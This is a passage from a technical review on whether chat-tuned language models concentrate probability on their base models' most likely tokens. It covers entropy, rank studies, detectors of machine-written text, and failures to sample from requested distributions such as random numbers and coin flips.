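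Any reference an auditor uses must be given the same conversation as the model under test. Tian compared models' answers in fresh conversations with the same models' answers late in long ones. Gemma-3-27B picked 3 as its random digit 94% of the time in a fresh conversation, but late in a long one it picked 7 in 77% of cases. A test with fresh-conversation references flagged this unchanged model every time. Tian's alternative sends the full conversation to the genuine model several times at each turn and ranks the suspect reply among the answers. On two closed models, it raised a false alarm in 5.6% of sessions without a substitution and caught 81% of substitutions after four turns. This method needs only text, but because its reference is the claimed model itself, it can show that a reply came from a different model but can't show that the claimed model is head-biased.

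## Do chat-tuned models write more predictable text than their base models?

A chat-tuned model assigns very high probability to each token of its own replies, much higher than a base model assigns to its own text, so the replies are predictable under the chat-tuned model's own distribution. The base model could still assign those replies low probability, and head bias relative to the base model depends on the base model's probabilities. Most studies of free-form text measure the entropy of the model that generated it, so there is stronger evidence that chat-tuned models concentrate probability on fewer tokens than that they over-select the base model's most probable tokens.

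### The branching factor

The most striking published figure is a fall from about 12 to 1.2 in the number of plausible next steps. It comes from Yang and colleagues, who treat the possible replies to a prompt as a tree that splits at every token. A tree that splits into B equally likely branches at each of N steps has B^N equally likely endings and an entropy of N × log B. The branching factor is the B that gives such a tree the same entropy as the model's actual replies:

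branching factor = exp(total entropy of the reply / N)

The "soup" distribution from the first section has an entropy of 1.25 nats, or a branching factor of 3.5. Squaring and rescaling its probabilities lowers the branching factor to 2.2.

Yang and colleagues compared base and chat-tuned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3, sampling 50 replies per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For short replies, they computed the entropy at every position. For long ones, they used the average surprisal of the sampled tokens, which approaches the average entropy as the text grows. The prompts included exam questions, news writing, stories, writing with certain words banned, and strings of random characters.

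Overall, the base models' branching factor was two to five times that of the chat-tuned models. The fall from 12 to 1.2 is an extreme case from the first few positions of the reply. Chat tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

Some of this difference may come from the format. The chat-tuned models received their official templates, and Yun and colleagues found that a template alone makes replies less varied. The contexts differ too, because each model continues its own text.

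The branching factor also tended to fall during a reply, in both base and chat-tuned models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of the context with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model's own text accumulated. This happened in both kinds of model, so chat tuning can't be the cause of the general decline, though it does lower the starting level and make the early drop steeper.

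The difference between base and chat-tuned models nearly disappeared in a test at temperature 0.6, again with top-p at 0.9. On science and maths questions, the branching factor was 1.31 for Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its chat-tuned version. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 pair, it was 1.35 for the base model and 1.31 for the chat-tuned one. Lowering the temperature sharpens both models' distributions, but it narrows the base model's more because that distribution is wider to begin with.

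On the same questions, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and removing truncation cut the 70B base model's accuracy from 78.0% to 63.5%, while its chat-tuned version only fell from 78.5% to 75.9%. A higher temperature brings in few alternatives when the distribution is already concentrated. The small chat-tuned model lost more accuracy than the large one, dropping from 63.0% to 50.5%.

### Openings such as "Sure"

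Yang and colleagues suspect that base models already contain these narrow paths, and that chat tuning mainly steers models onto them with stock openings such as "Sure". They tested this by "nudging" the base model Llama-3-70B. It wrote most of each reply, but the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of the supplied words came early in the reply, and the base model's branching factor dropped after them.

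A few words can therefore greatly narrow a base model's range of continuations without changing its parameters. The style of those words may not be the cause, because the method supplies them exactly where the base model is uncertain, and any fitting word might settle that uncertainty. Supplying openings of the same length from human replies would test whether the assistant's style matters.

A chat-tuned model's opening can be narrow without being head-biased. The comparison is simple at the first token of a reply, where the two models have the same context apart from the template. A branching factor of 12 corresponds to an entropy of log 12, or 2.48 nats. If the chat-tuned model always opens with the same word, that word's surprisal under the base model is below 2.48 nats only if the base model gives it a probability above 1/12, or about 8%.

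Suppose the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 2%. The surprisal is then 3.91 nats and the surprisal-entropy gap is +1.43, which is on the tail side, as with the model in the previous section that always picked B. The fall in branching factor doesn't show whether the base model gives the real openings more or less than that 8%.

### Base models are too random in long texts

A chat-tuned model can look too concentrated compared with its base model because the base model's distribution is too spread out. Cao and colleagues checked base models against human writing by comparing each model's entropy on its own text with its log loss, or average surprisal, on human text. They call a model entropy-calibrated if the two are equal. They tested four families of base models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. Each dataset had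 5,000 examples, and for each one the model received 128 tokens of human text and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens.

Log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from the start of a text to its end. When the models generated their own text, entropy started close to that log loss and rose as the text went on.

The likely reason is that an odd token can derail the text that follows, so errors accumulate. Developers truncate for the same reason. According to a theorem that Cao and colleagues cite, if the model's divergence from human text is ε, its entropy at step t can differ from the log loss by at most ε + √(ε × t). For ε = 0.01, the difference can be at most 0.11 nats at the first step and 3.17 at the thousandth.

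Larger models barely improve on this for ordinary prose. In a simplified version of the problem, the model derails when it generates a token that it saw only once in training. If token frequencies follow a power law with exponent α, the chance of that scales as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. For code, α is about 1.5, so ten times the data cuts the chance by a little more than half. For prose, α is close to 1, so the power is close to 0 and more data hardly helps. The measured errors similarly fell with model size for code and stayed almost the same for prose.

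This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, whose base models became more predictable as they wrote. The sampling settings probably explain the difference. A top-p of 0.9 removes the rare tokens that start the drift, while Cao and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. G. and Lindsey sampled 20 continuations of web text from the base version of Llama-3.1-70B at each of several temperatures. Entropy fell over the course of the text at low temperatures, stayed roughly level at temperature 1 and rose at a high temperature. Whether a base model becomes more or less predictable as it writes therefore depends partly on the sampling settings.

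Instruction tuning lowered entropy, but it also raised log loss on human text. Lowering the base model's temperature to between 0.8 and 0.95 had the same two effects. These invented averages, in nats, show what this means for the yardstick:

| Model | Entropy on its own text | Log loss on human text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Moderately tuned | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Heavily tuned | 1.5 | 2.9 | −1.4 |

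The moderately tuned model is more concentrated than its base, but its entropy is now right by the standard of human text. Part of the concentration corrects a fault in the base model, and only the concentration beyond that is excessive. A comparison with the base alone would treat all of it as a fault. However, of the 0.5 nats that disappeared, 0.1 came from predicting human text less well.

In the study itself, the largest instruction-tuned models overshot, as in the bottom row, but the relation between size and overshoot varied between model families. The task was to continue documents, so the study doesn't show how much of the concentration in ordinary chat replies is a correction.

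The loss of accuracy on human text isn't inevitable in principle. Cao and colleagues proved that one can calibrate entropy without it by also taking into account where each token leads:

new probability of a token ∝ (old probability)^(1 + a) × exp(−a × expected entropy of the rest of the text after that token)

When a is positive, the first factor is ordinary sharpening. The second penalises tokens that are likely to raise the entropy of the text that follows, so an unusual word that is unlikely to do so loses less probability than it would under ordinary sharpening. The proof assumes that accurate predictors of future entropy can be trained. The procedure needs a separate predictor for every vocabulary token at every position, so it is impractical.

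### Models are most concentrated on their own writing

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an early study of RLHF models, found that how much tuning concentrated a model's predictions depended on the text. Raising every probability to the same power would instead concentrate them on any text. The study compared base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with their RLHF versions. When the RLHF models continued their own writing, their top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For the base models, the average was well below 0.7 on both their own writing and human text.

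The RLHF models were not concentrated in this way on human text, where they gave a non-negligible probability (above one in a hundred million) to slightly more tokens than the base models did. They also predicted human text worse than their base models in all nine collections tested, including conversations with chat assistants, and further training on those collections didn't close the gap. A single exponent applied everywhere can't produce this pattern.

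Li and colleagues also found that the concentration is uneven within a reply. They generated 100 replies to each of 80 prompts and searched for shared passages. They used a top-p of 0.9 for the RLHF models and 0.7 for the base models so that the two groups would have a similar overall variety of phrases. The most common ten-token sequence still appeared in 60% of the RLHF replies on average. Several such passages, which they call anchor spans, tended to recur in the same order with more varied text between them.

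Those results left open whether the models react to their own text or to assistant-style text in general. To distinguish these possibilities, G. and Lindsey had five chat-tuned models from different developers answer the same 20 prompts. Each model then read all five sets of replies while the researchers measured the entropy of its next-token distribution. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own replies.

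When given the same texts, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B had no lower entropy on the chat-tuned version's replies than on the other texts, which suggests that those replies were not simply easier to predict. The chat-tuned version also had lower entropy when the text was in the assistant's turn, while the format made only a modest difference to the base version.

This effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The same researchers found a much larger difference between chat replies, with a median of 0.02 nats, and web text, with a median of 1.74. Most of that difference must come from the kind of text and the format.

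The researchers use the term implicit recognition for the way the output distribution responds to the source of the text. The term doesn't imply that the model can say who wrote something. Models could also report that someone else had written the start of their reply, but this relied on a different internal mechanism. Implicit recognition seems to come partly from an internal signal that tracks how unlikely the latest token was under the model's previous prediction. Artificially changing this signal changed the output entropy. A model's own text contains few unlikely tokens, which keeps the signal low and the next distribution narrow, so the model continues to sample few unlikely tokens.

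The topic of a chat-tuned model's open-ended reply was also largely determined before the first token. When the researchers started the reply on a different topic, entropy rose. Using human-written contexts to keep contexts comparable, as suggested in the previous section, therefore removes some of the concentration that appears when chat-tuned models are used normally.

### How the base model ranks the chosen tokens

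Rank studies come closer to measuring head bias because they check how the base model ranks each token the chat-tuned model produces. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, a chat-tuned Llama-2-7B answered 1,000 instructions. Of its tokens, 77.7% were also the base model's top choice, and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. Disagreements were most common early in the reply and mostly involved stylistic or cautionary words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". Words that conveyed facts were usually the base model's top choice as well.

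*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to compare supervised fine-tuning with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

| Study and training | Top-ranked by the reference | Ranked second or third | Ranked lower |
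|---|---|---|---|
| *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, chat tuning | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The last two rows compare each trained model with the checkpoint from which its training started. The study started from two Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, and at least the DeepSeek model had already been post-trained. These rows therefore measure the effect of some extra training rather than the full difference between a base model and a chat model. Supervised fine-tuning also ran for about 1,500 steps, while GRPO ran for only 190 steps at a fifth of the learning rate. Still, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found the same contrast after maths training, where reinforcement learning changed ranks less than supervised fine-tuning did.

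A base model's own samples would also consist largely of its top tokens, because many positions have only one plausible continuation. The expected share is the average probability that the base gives to its top token in the same contexts. A figure of 77.7% or 95.1% indicates a strong preference for the head only if it is well above that share.

Suppose that at 70% of positions, the base model gives its top two tokens probabilities of 98% and 2%. At the other 30%, it gives four tokens probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Sampling from the base model would then pick the top token at 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 80.6% of positions on average. An observed share of 77.7% would be slightly lower than expected.

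Both rank studies also used greedy decoding, which always takes the writer's top token. The next table shows how this changes the share in the invented example:

| Writer | Share when sampled at temperature 1 | Share with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| The base model itself | 80.6% | 100% |
| A copy with every probability squared and rescaled | 86.0% | 100% |
| The same copy, with the top two options swapped at the open positions | 79.0% | 70% |

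Squaring probabilities doesn't change their order, so greedy decoding gives the same result for the base model and its sharpened copy. Comparing the greedy share with the expected 80.6% would therefore give a head excess of 19.4 percentage points for both models, when the true excess is 5.4 points for the copy and zero for the base model.

Greedy decoding inflates the share wherever the two models have the same top token and lowers it where they don't. In the published studies, the top tokens matched at most positions, so greedy decoding probably inflated the figures overall. To measure head bias, a researcher would need to sample the replies at temperature 1 and subtract the expected share. Li and colleagues' figure of below 0.7 can't be used as the expected share, because it was measured on other kinds of text.

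Other work suggests that much of the change from reinforcement learning happens without moving tokens far in rank. *Rebellious Student* (2026) selected the positions where training had changed the next-token distribution most. After GRPO, about 80% of the top candidates at those positions were the same as in the starting model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) likewise found that most of the tokens a trained Qwen2.5-32B favoured at such positions had already ranked highly before training. Training had mostly redistributed probability among existing candidates. That could well be sharpening, but ranks don't measure how concentrated the probability is.

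### High reward can mean low probability

RLHF also has a feature that pulls against the base model's head. Its training objective rewards good replies and penalises distance from the starting model. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from the distribution that best satisfies this objective:

aligned probability of reply y = p(y) × exp(r(y) / λ) / Z

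Here p(y) is the probability of the whole reply under the model before alignment, r(y) is its reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and averaging over many replies sampled from the aligned model gives:

average log p(y) + average r(y) / λ ≈ log Z − entropy of the aligned model

The right-hand side is the same for every large sample from a given aligned model, so a sample with a higher average reward than another must have a lower average log-probability under the original model. With λ = 0.1, an extra half point of reward goes with a drop of 5 nats per reply. Tan and colleagues also observed this trade-off in open-source RLHF models, and showed that changing the decoding settings can trade reward for log-probability or the reverse.

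The result explains how a model can have very low entropy and still favour phrases that were unlikely under its base model, if those phrases receive enough reward. However, it only compares samples from one aligned model with each other, so it doesn't establish that aligned replies are less probable than the base model's own samples.

In Franca and Tong's decomposition, chat tuning clearly lowers the writing model's entropy but adds divergence from the base model, and that divergence can cancel the gain in predictability.

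### Detectors of machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text offer evidence from a third model, neither the writer nor its base. They rely on the observation that language models choose likely words more often than people do. GLTR, a 2019 tool by Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, used the average probability of a text's words and the number of words in each band of probability ranks. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) improved on this by comparing each token with the alternatives at the same position.

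Their method has three steps. A model reads the passage and, at each position, samples alternative tokens while the preceding text stays fixed. A scoring model computes the log-probabilities of the actual tokens and of the alternatives. The detector then subtracts the expected total from the actual one and divides by the standard deviation:

curvature = (log-probability of the passage − mean for the alternatives) / standard deviation for the alternatives

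Bao and colleagues call this conditional probability curvature. Machine-written passages typically scored around 3, and human passages close to 0.

If the same model supplies the alternatives and the scores, the numerator is the surprisal-entropy gap with its sign reversed, multiplied by the number of tokens. This links the detector to head bias. In the previous section's worked example, the gap was −0.334 nats, and the reference's surprisal has a standard deviation of 0.717. For a passage of n tokens, the curvature is 0.334 × n / (0.717 × √n), or about 0.47 × √n. It reaches 3 after 41 tokens and 4.7 after 100, although the bias per token is the same. Curvature therefore measures how detectable the bias is in a passage of a given length, so a study of head bias would do better to report the gap.

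The detector was also highly accurate on text from five older models without chat tuning: GPT-2, OPT-2.7B, GPT-Neo-2.7B, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The next table shows its AUROC, the probability that a random machine-written passage scores higher than a random human-written one, where 0.5 is chance. The other two columns show the AUROC for simpler scores from the same study.

| Writer | Scoring model | Average log-probability | Average entropy | Curvature |
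|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models without chat tuning | The writer itself | 0.868 | 0.505 | 0.989 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.936 | 0.266 | 0.962 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.821 | 0.379 | 0.906 |

(For the two chat models, GPT-J supplied the alternative tokens in the curvature column.)

The detector did better on the five models in the first row than on ChatGPT and GPT-4. Even when the same outside models did the scoring, its AUROC on the five was 0.968. It should have failed on those five if chat tuning alone caused the difference between human and machine text.

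A model can produce text with positive curvature without chat tuning. When a model scores its own plainly sampled text, the average gap is zero, so a clearly positive curvature points to decoding settings that favoured the head. If a different model scores the text, a positive value can also mean that the writing model's distribution is more concentrated than the scorer's, or that the two models learned from different text.

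The entropy column may show a difference more specific to chat models. For the five older models, the scorer's entropy was no different on machine and human passages. For ChatGPT, the AUROC was 0.266, which means that GPT-Neo had lower entropy on the ChatGPT passage than on the human one in about 73% of random pairs. The next word was apparently easier for the scorer to predict in ChatGPT's text. But the rows also differ in the scoring model, the datasets and the size of the models that wrote the text, so chat tuning is only one possible reason.

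A cleaner test would give a base model and its chat-tuned version the same prompts, sample both at temperature 1 without truncation, and score both sets of passages with one outside model. The difference between their average gaps would measure the effect of chat tuning, as scored by that outside model. Comparing both sets with the human passages would show which model's text is closer to ordinary writing.

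## What happens when the target distribution is known in advance?

A prompt can specify the distribution that the answers should follow, for example "answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%" or "pick a random number from 1 to 10". Researchers can then send the same prompt many times in separate conversations and compare the share of each answer with the requested distribution. They don't need an answer key, because A and B are both acceptable in any single reply. The test needs only the model's text output, so it also works on closed models. Researchers need a base model only to find out whether post-training caused a failure.

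Most of these studies measure the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed and requested shares. If a model is asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, but produces a 95/5 split, the distance is ½ × (|0.95 − 0.70| + |0.05 − 0.30|) = 0.25. A quarter of the answers would have to change from A to B to match the request. A 45/55 split has the same distance but errs in the opposite direction.

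A large enough distance indicates the direction of the error. A model that always answers A is 0.30 away from the 70/30 target, which is the furthest that over-selecting A can take it. In general, if the most likely option has a requested probability of p, over-selecting it can't produce a distance above 1 − p, because the other options have a combined requested probability of only 1 − p. Any larger distance means that the model chose the most likely option too rarely.

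### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a 70/30 split between A and B, it always gave the more likely option. When they swapped the two percentages, it switched from A to B in all 200 calls. The model therefore used the percentages in the prompt, but only to pick the more likely option.

The failure occurs before the software draws a token. The model's scores for A and B differed by 14.75, which gives B a probability of about one in 2.5 million. A 70/30 split requires a difference of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Temperature divides the difference, so the right split would need a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's API allows at most 2. Without the sentence about percentages, the difference was only 6.5, so asking for B 30% of the time had made B less likely.

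Jang and colleagues then tried eight ways of requesting one sample per call, on five target distributions. These included telling the model about its earlier errors, giving it 20 examples and asking it to reason in steps. The average distance from the target stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. It fell to 0.03 when they asked the model to describe the distribution instead, either as a list of 20 draws or as a set of probabilities that other software could sample from.

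One of the eight methods shows how reasoning can fail to help. The model had to write down a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it was below 0.7 and B otherwise. On the 70/30 task, the model applied this rule correctly but answered A every time, because its numbers weren't random enough and ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65.

A model can describe a distribution well with the same text every time, so it can put nearly all its probability on that text. But to sample from the distribution across separate calls, it must spread its probability over several answers. The lists of 20 were descriptions rather than samples. Ten lists for the same target had their items in almost the same order, which independent draws would not produce. When the researchers asked for a list of just one item, the failure returned.

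A model could also succeed at describing these targets by copying the percentages from the prompt. A test with opinion surveys, where the prompt didn't contain the target, rules this out as the full explanation. For 100 questions from the Pew Research Center, GPT-4o either answered as 100 different people, one call each, or estimated the distribution of public answers in a single call. The average distance from the real survey results was 0.46 for the simulated people and 0.22 for the estimate. In 57 of 100 cases, 50 repeated calls with the same person and question all gave the same answer. This isn't an error in itself, since a real person might also answer consistently, but the simulated people's combined answers still didn't match the survey.

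*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found the same contrast in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Across five families of distributions, the model correctly identified the family and parameters for 90% to 100% of targets. But its samples had median distances of 0.37 to 0.82 from the targets, after subtracting the error a perfect sampler would show by chance, and larger models did no better.

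### Base models compared with their chat-tuned versions

To see whether post-training matters, Jang and colleagues ran three open-weight base models and their chat-tuned versions on the same five targets, with 200 calls per target at temperature 1 and no truncation. The base models had average distances of about 0.2, while a perfect sampler would still average about 0.04 by chance. Chat tuning raised the average by 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.26 for Mistral-7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B.

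The next table shows the chat-tuned versions, along with GPT-4o, which has no available base model. The second column gives the distance for a model that always picks the most likely option, or one of the tied options if there is a tie.

| Requested percentages | Always the top option | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
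| 50 / 50 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 40 / 10 / 0 / 10 / 40 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50 / 20 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Qwen's distances all equal those of a model that always gives the top option. Mistral's 0.73 on the fourth target is above the limit of 0.60, so Mistral must have under-selected both options that should each have come up 40% of the time. Its average therefore includes some error other than over-selection.

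OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, also has public checkpoints for each training stage. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures show when sampling got worse but not what each method would do alone.

More training of any kind could have caused this, so the researchers also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen2.5 base model trained further on trillions of tokens of non-instruction data. Its average distance was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the original base model and 0.540 for the chat-tuned version, so extra training on its own did not increase the distance.

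The prompts are a possible confounder. The base models saw three worked examples before the question, while the chat-tuned models saw a chat template and no examples. Jang and colleagues removed this difference by changing only the weights:

weights = base weights + α × (chat-tuned weights − base weights)

With the base-style prompt throughout, Qwen's average distance rose from 0.198 at α = 0 to 0.459 at α = 1. This increase is about three quarters of the gap in the main comparison, so the prompts may account for some of the rest. At α = 1.25, which goes beyond the released model, the distance reached 0.519. The average probability of the model's top answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95 over the same range, so the distribution became more concentrated as well as less accurate.

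### A step at 50%

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, tested splits much closer to even than 70/30. They asked models to output "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, made 100 calls for each value of p, and plotted the share of "1" answers against p. A faithful sampler would produce a diagonal line. All eight models produced something close to a step, with almost no "1" answers below p = 50% and almost all "1" answers above it. At p = 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model from Google, answered "1" in 2% of calls. Raising its temperature to 2 made essentially no difference.

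Ordinary sharpening would have to raise the requested probabilities to a power of about 19 (log(98/2) / log(55/45)) to turn 45/55 into 2/98. The worked example of head bias used an exponent of 2. Near 50%, the models behave almost as if they had been asked which option is more likely.

Yang and Zhang's summary score is four times the area between a model's curve and the diagonal. A faithful sampler scores 0, and a perfect step scores 1 because it leaves two triangles with an area of one eighth each. When Gemini gave two answers in the same reply, its first answers scored 0.958, but the average of the two scored 0.501. The average was 0.138 with ten answers per reply. Later answers seemed to compensate for earlier ones.

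This compensation brings the average closer to the requested probability but doesn't make the answers independent. With p = 15% and ten answers per reply, most models' replies clustered heavily around exactly one "1". Independent draws would produce exactly one "1" in only 35% of replies.

Models also have a bias towards certain words, but it affected the output only when the requested shares were equal. Gemini produced "sun" far more often than "moon" when the prompt requested each half the time. When the researchers lowered the requested share of "sun" to 49%, Gemini never produced it, even when it came first in the prompt. The same happened with the other ten word pairs.

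In a more realistic task, a piece of genetic sequence matched two genes equally well, and earlier pieces had matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times. All five models tested worked out that they should answer A 40% of the time, but then answered B nearly every time. Yang and Zhang suspect that reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer is the cause, but they didn't compare base models with their chat-tuned versions.

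### Random numbers

When a model is asked for a random number from 1 to 10, each number should come up 10% of the time, so the target distribution has no head to over-select. If the model outputs "7" every time, its output distribution is far too concentrated, but this is head bias only if the base model already favoured 7.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama-3.1 and four post-trained versions of it for a random integer from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 valid answers from each. The base model's answers were the closest to uniform at both sizes tested, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The number 7 was already its most common answer, and post-training made it much more common. Meta's own chat-tuned version gave 7 most of the time, while a version with only supervised fine-tuning deviated least from uniform among the four. The 70-billion-parameter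 versions were all less uniform than the smaller ones.

Asking for ten numbers in one reply made the totals more even, but the post-trained models then avoided repeating numbers. Their sequences most often contained no repeats, which should happen only about once in 650 random sequences. Truly random sequences of this kind most often contain three repeated numbers, as the base model's did. Choices can therefore be predictable even when the totals are even. Predictability made the models lose games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read their probabilities. Per hundred games, the 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more than it won, and Meta's chat-tuned version lost 50 more than it won.

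Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability of every possible answer, which avoids sampling error. The calculation includes the probability that the model stops after the number, because otherwise the probability of "1" would include answers such as "17". In all 15 pairs of open-weight models, the chat-tuned version's distribution was further from uniform than the base model's. For Gemma-3-4B choosing from 1 to 30, the distance from uniform rose from 0.135 to 0.966, just below the maximum of 0.967. The chat-tuned version gave 17 a probability of essentially 1. Across models, top-p truncation at 0.95 typically added only 0.035 to the distance, so the decoding settings explain little of the effect.

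Some of the chat-tuned models' habits look like exaggerated versions of the base models' habits. Base models chose the lowest and highest numbers 0.30 to 0.60 times as often as a typical number in between, and chat-tuned models almost never chose them. Base models gave multiples of 10 roughly their fair share, however, while chat-tuned models gave them at most 12% of it. Ansari concludes that tuning created this avoidance of multiples of 10. But when a model puts nearly all its probability on 17, every other number drops below its fair share, so concentration alone could explain part of the apparent avoidance.

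The chat-tuned models also didn't converge on the same number. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it picked 37 in 52%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always picked 47. GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11% of calls.

### Order and shape calibration

Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities, but it also makes invalid answers more likely. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied this trade-off in 14 models and divided the problem into two parts. Order calibration means that every valid token ranks above every invalid one. Shape calibration means that each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that it can lead to. (Neither has to do with confidence in answers.)

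Suppose three next tokens are valid and should be equally likely. If a model gives them 90%, 6% and 3%, and an invalid token 1%, it ranks the valid tokens above the invalid one but divides the probability too unevenly among them. Keeping only the top three tokens and raising the temperature would fix this. If the model instead gives the valid tokens 40%, 30% and 10%, and the invalid one 20%, the ranking is wrong too, and keeping the top three would include the invalid token and exclude a valid one.

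The researchers used this idea as a test on tasks where they knew all the valid answers. They gave a filter the number of valid tokens at each step, but not their identities, and it kept that many of the top-ranked tokens. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, this filter combined with temperature achieved full validity and full variety. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, so only the shape of its probability distribution was wrong. When models had to produce random digits with a limited sum, the filter fell short because some invalid tokens ranked above valid ones.

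The researchers measured diversity as exp(entropy) among valid answers, divided by the number of valid answers. They proved that if a model's probabilities fall geometrically with rank and temperature is the only adjustment, keeping almost every reply valid at least halves the diversity at each position with a choice. These losses multiply over a reply, so after three such positions at most about an eighth of the diversity remains.

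Shape failures are the ones that resemble head bias, because a few valid options take most of the probability. But the study compares models against an even spread over valid answers, which a base model may not match either. It does not identify which part of training causes the problem.

### Evidence that complicates the picture

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" across 50 phrasings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every open-weight model they tested, base or instruction-tuned, favoured heads.

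They then added a sentence stating how often the coin landed on heads. The base models largely ignored it and answered heads about 60% to 80% of the time whatever the figure. The chat-tuned models followed it somewhat better, especially when it was 0% or 100%. Models that concentrate their probability on one answer do well at those extremes, because only one answer is possible. A model can also score well without using the stated figure. A base model that always gives heads a 70% chance matches a 70% coin perfectly, but is off by 70 percentage points for a 0% coin.

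The base models did better in Jang and colleagues' study, possibly because their prompts included worked examples. Gupta and colleagues found that showing a model as few as three previous flips brought its probabilities much closer to the target. Base models may therefore need examples to show an ability that chat-tuned models can partly use from instructions alone.

The answer a model favours can also depend on the language of the prompt. According to *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered "Tails" to a fair coin toss in English, Chinese and Spanish, but answered "Heads" more often than "Tails" in French. Several other models split their answers nearly evenly in one language and heavily favoured one side in another.

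Chat-tuned models also differ in how they produce a list of samples. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for hundreds of numbers from a stated distribution in a single reply, and recorded the probabilities each model assigned at every step. In what they call D-models, including Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, the most likely number had an average probability above 0.9 even when the target distribution was nearly flat. In E-models, including Gemma-2 and GPT-4o, the probabilities at each step were closer to the target.

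The finished lists were much more alike than these probabilities suggest. Converted to total variation distance, the average error on a nearly flat target was about 0.11 for the D-models and 0.14 for the E-models. When the target gave one number 70%, the errors were 0.23 for the D-models and 0.16 for the E-models. A model can be almost certain of each next number and still write a balanced list, because the next number changes as the list grows. Conversely, GPT-4o is an E-model in this test but keeps giving the same answer in separate calls. Even the E-models gave their top number more probability than the target did.

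### Over-selection or the wrong favourite?

Researchers can distinguish over-selection from a wrong choice when the request has a clear favourite. A model that gives the favourite more often than requested is over-selecting, while one that mostly gives another option may have an equally concentrated distribution centred on the wrong answer.

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* has examples of both. The prompts describe someone picking a marble or other object at random, and the numbers of each colour determine the right probabilities. The table compares two of them with other cases:

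| Model and task | Requested or implied | Model's share | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answer A or B | A 70% | A 100% | Over-selection |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, answer 0 or 1 | 0 55% | 0 98% | Over-selection |
| GPT-4o, 98 blue and 99 red marbles | red 50.3% | red 99.7% | Over-selection |
| GPT-4o-mini, 51 purple and 98 white | white 66% | white 0.2% | Wrong favourite |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, biased coin | tails 99.5% | tails about 32% | Wrong favourite |

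GPT-4o-mini chose the colour that came first in the prompt. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* reports that such preferences depend on both the words and their order, and vary between models. Some models often pick the option with the higher number, while others favour the first or second one mentioned. A rule that always gave the more numerous option a probability of 70% was better calibrated than any of the 12 chat models on these problems. One clear benefit of chat tuning was that it raised the total probability of the valid options on the colour problems, from 0.38 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.54 to 1.00 for Gemma-2-27B.

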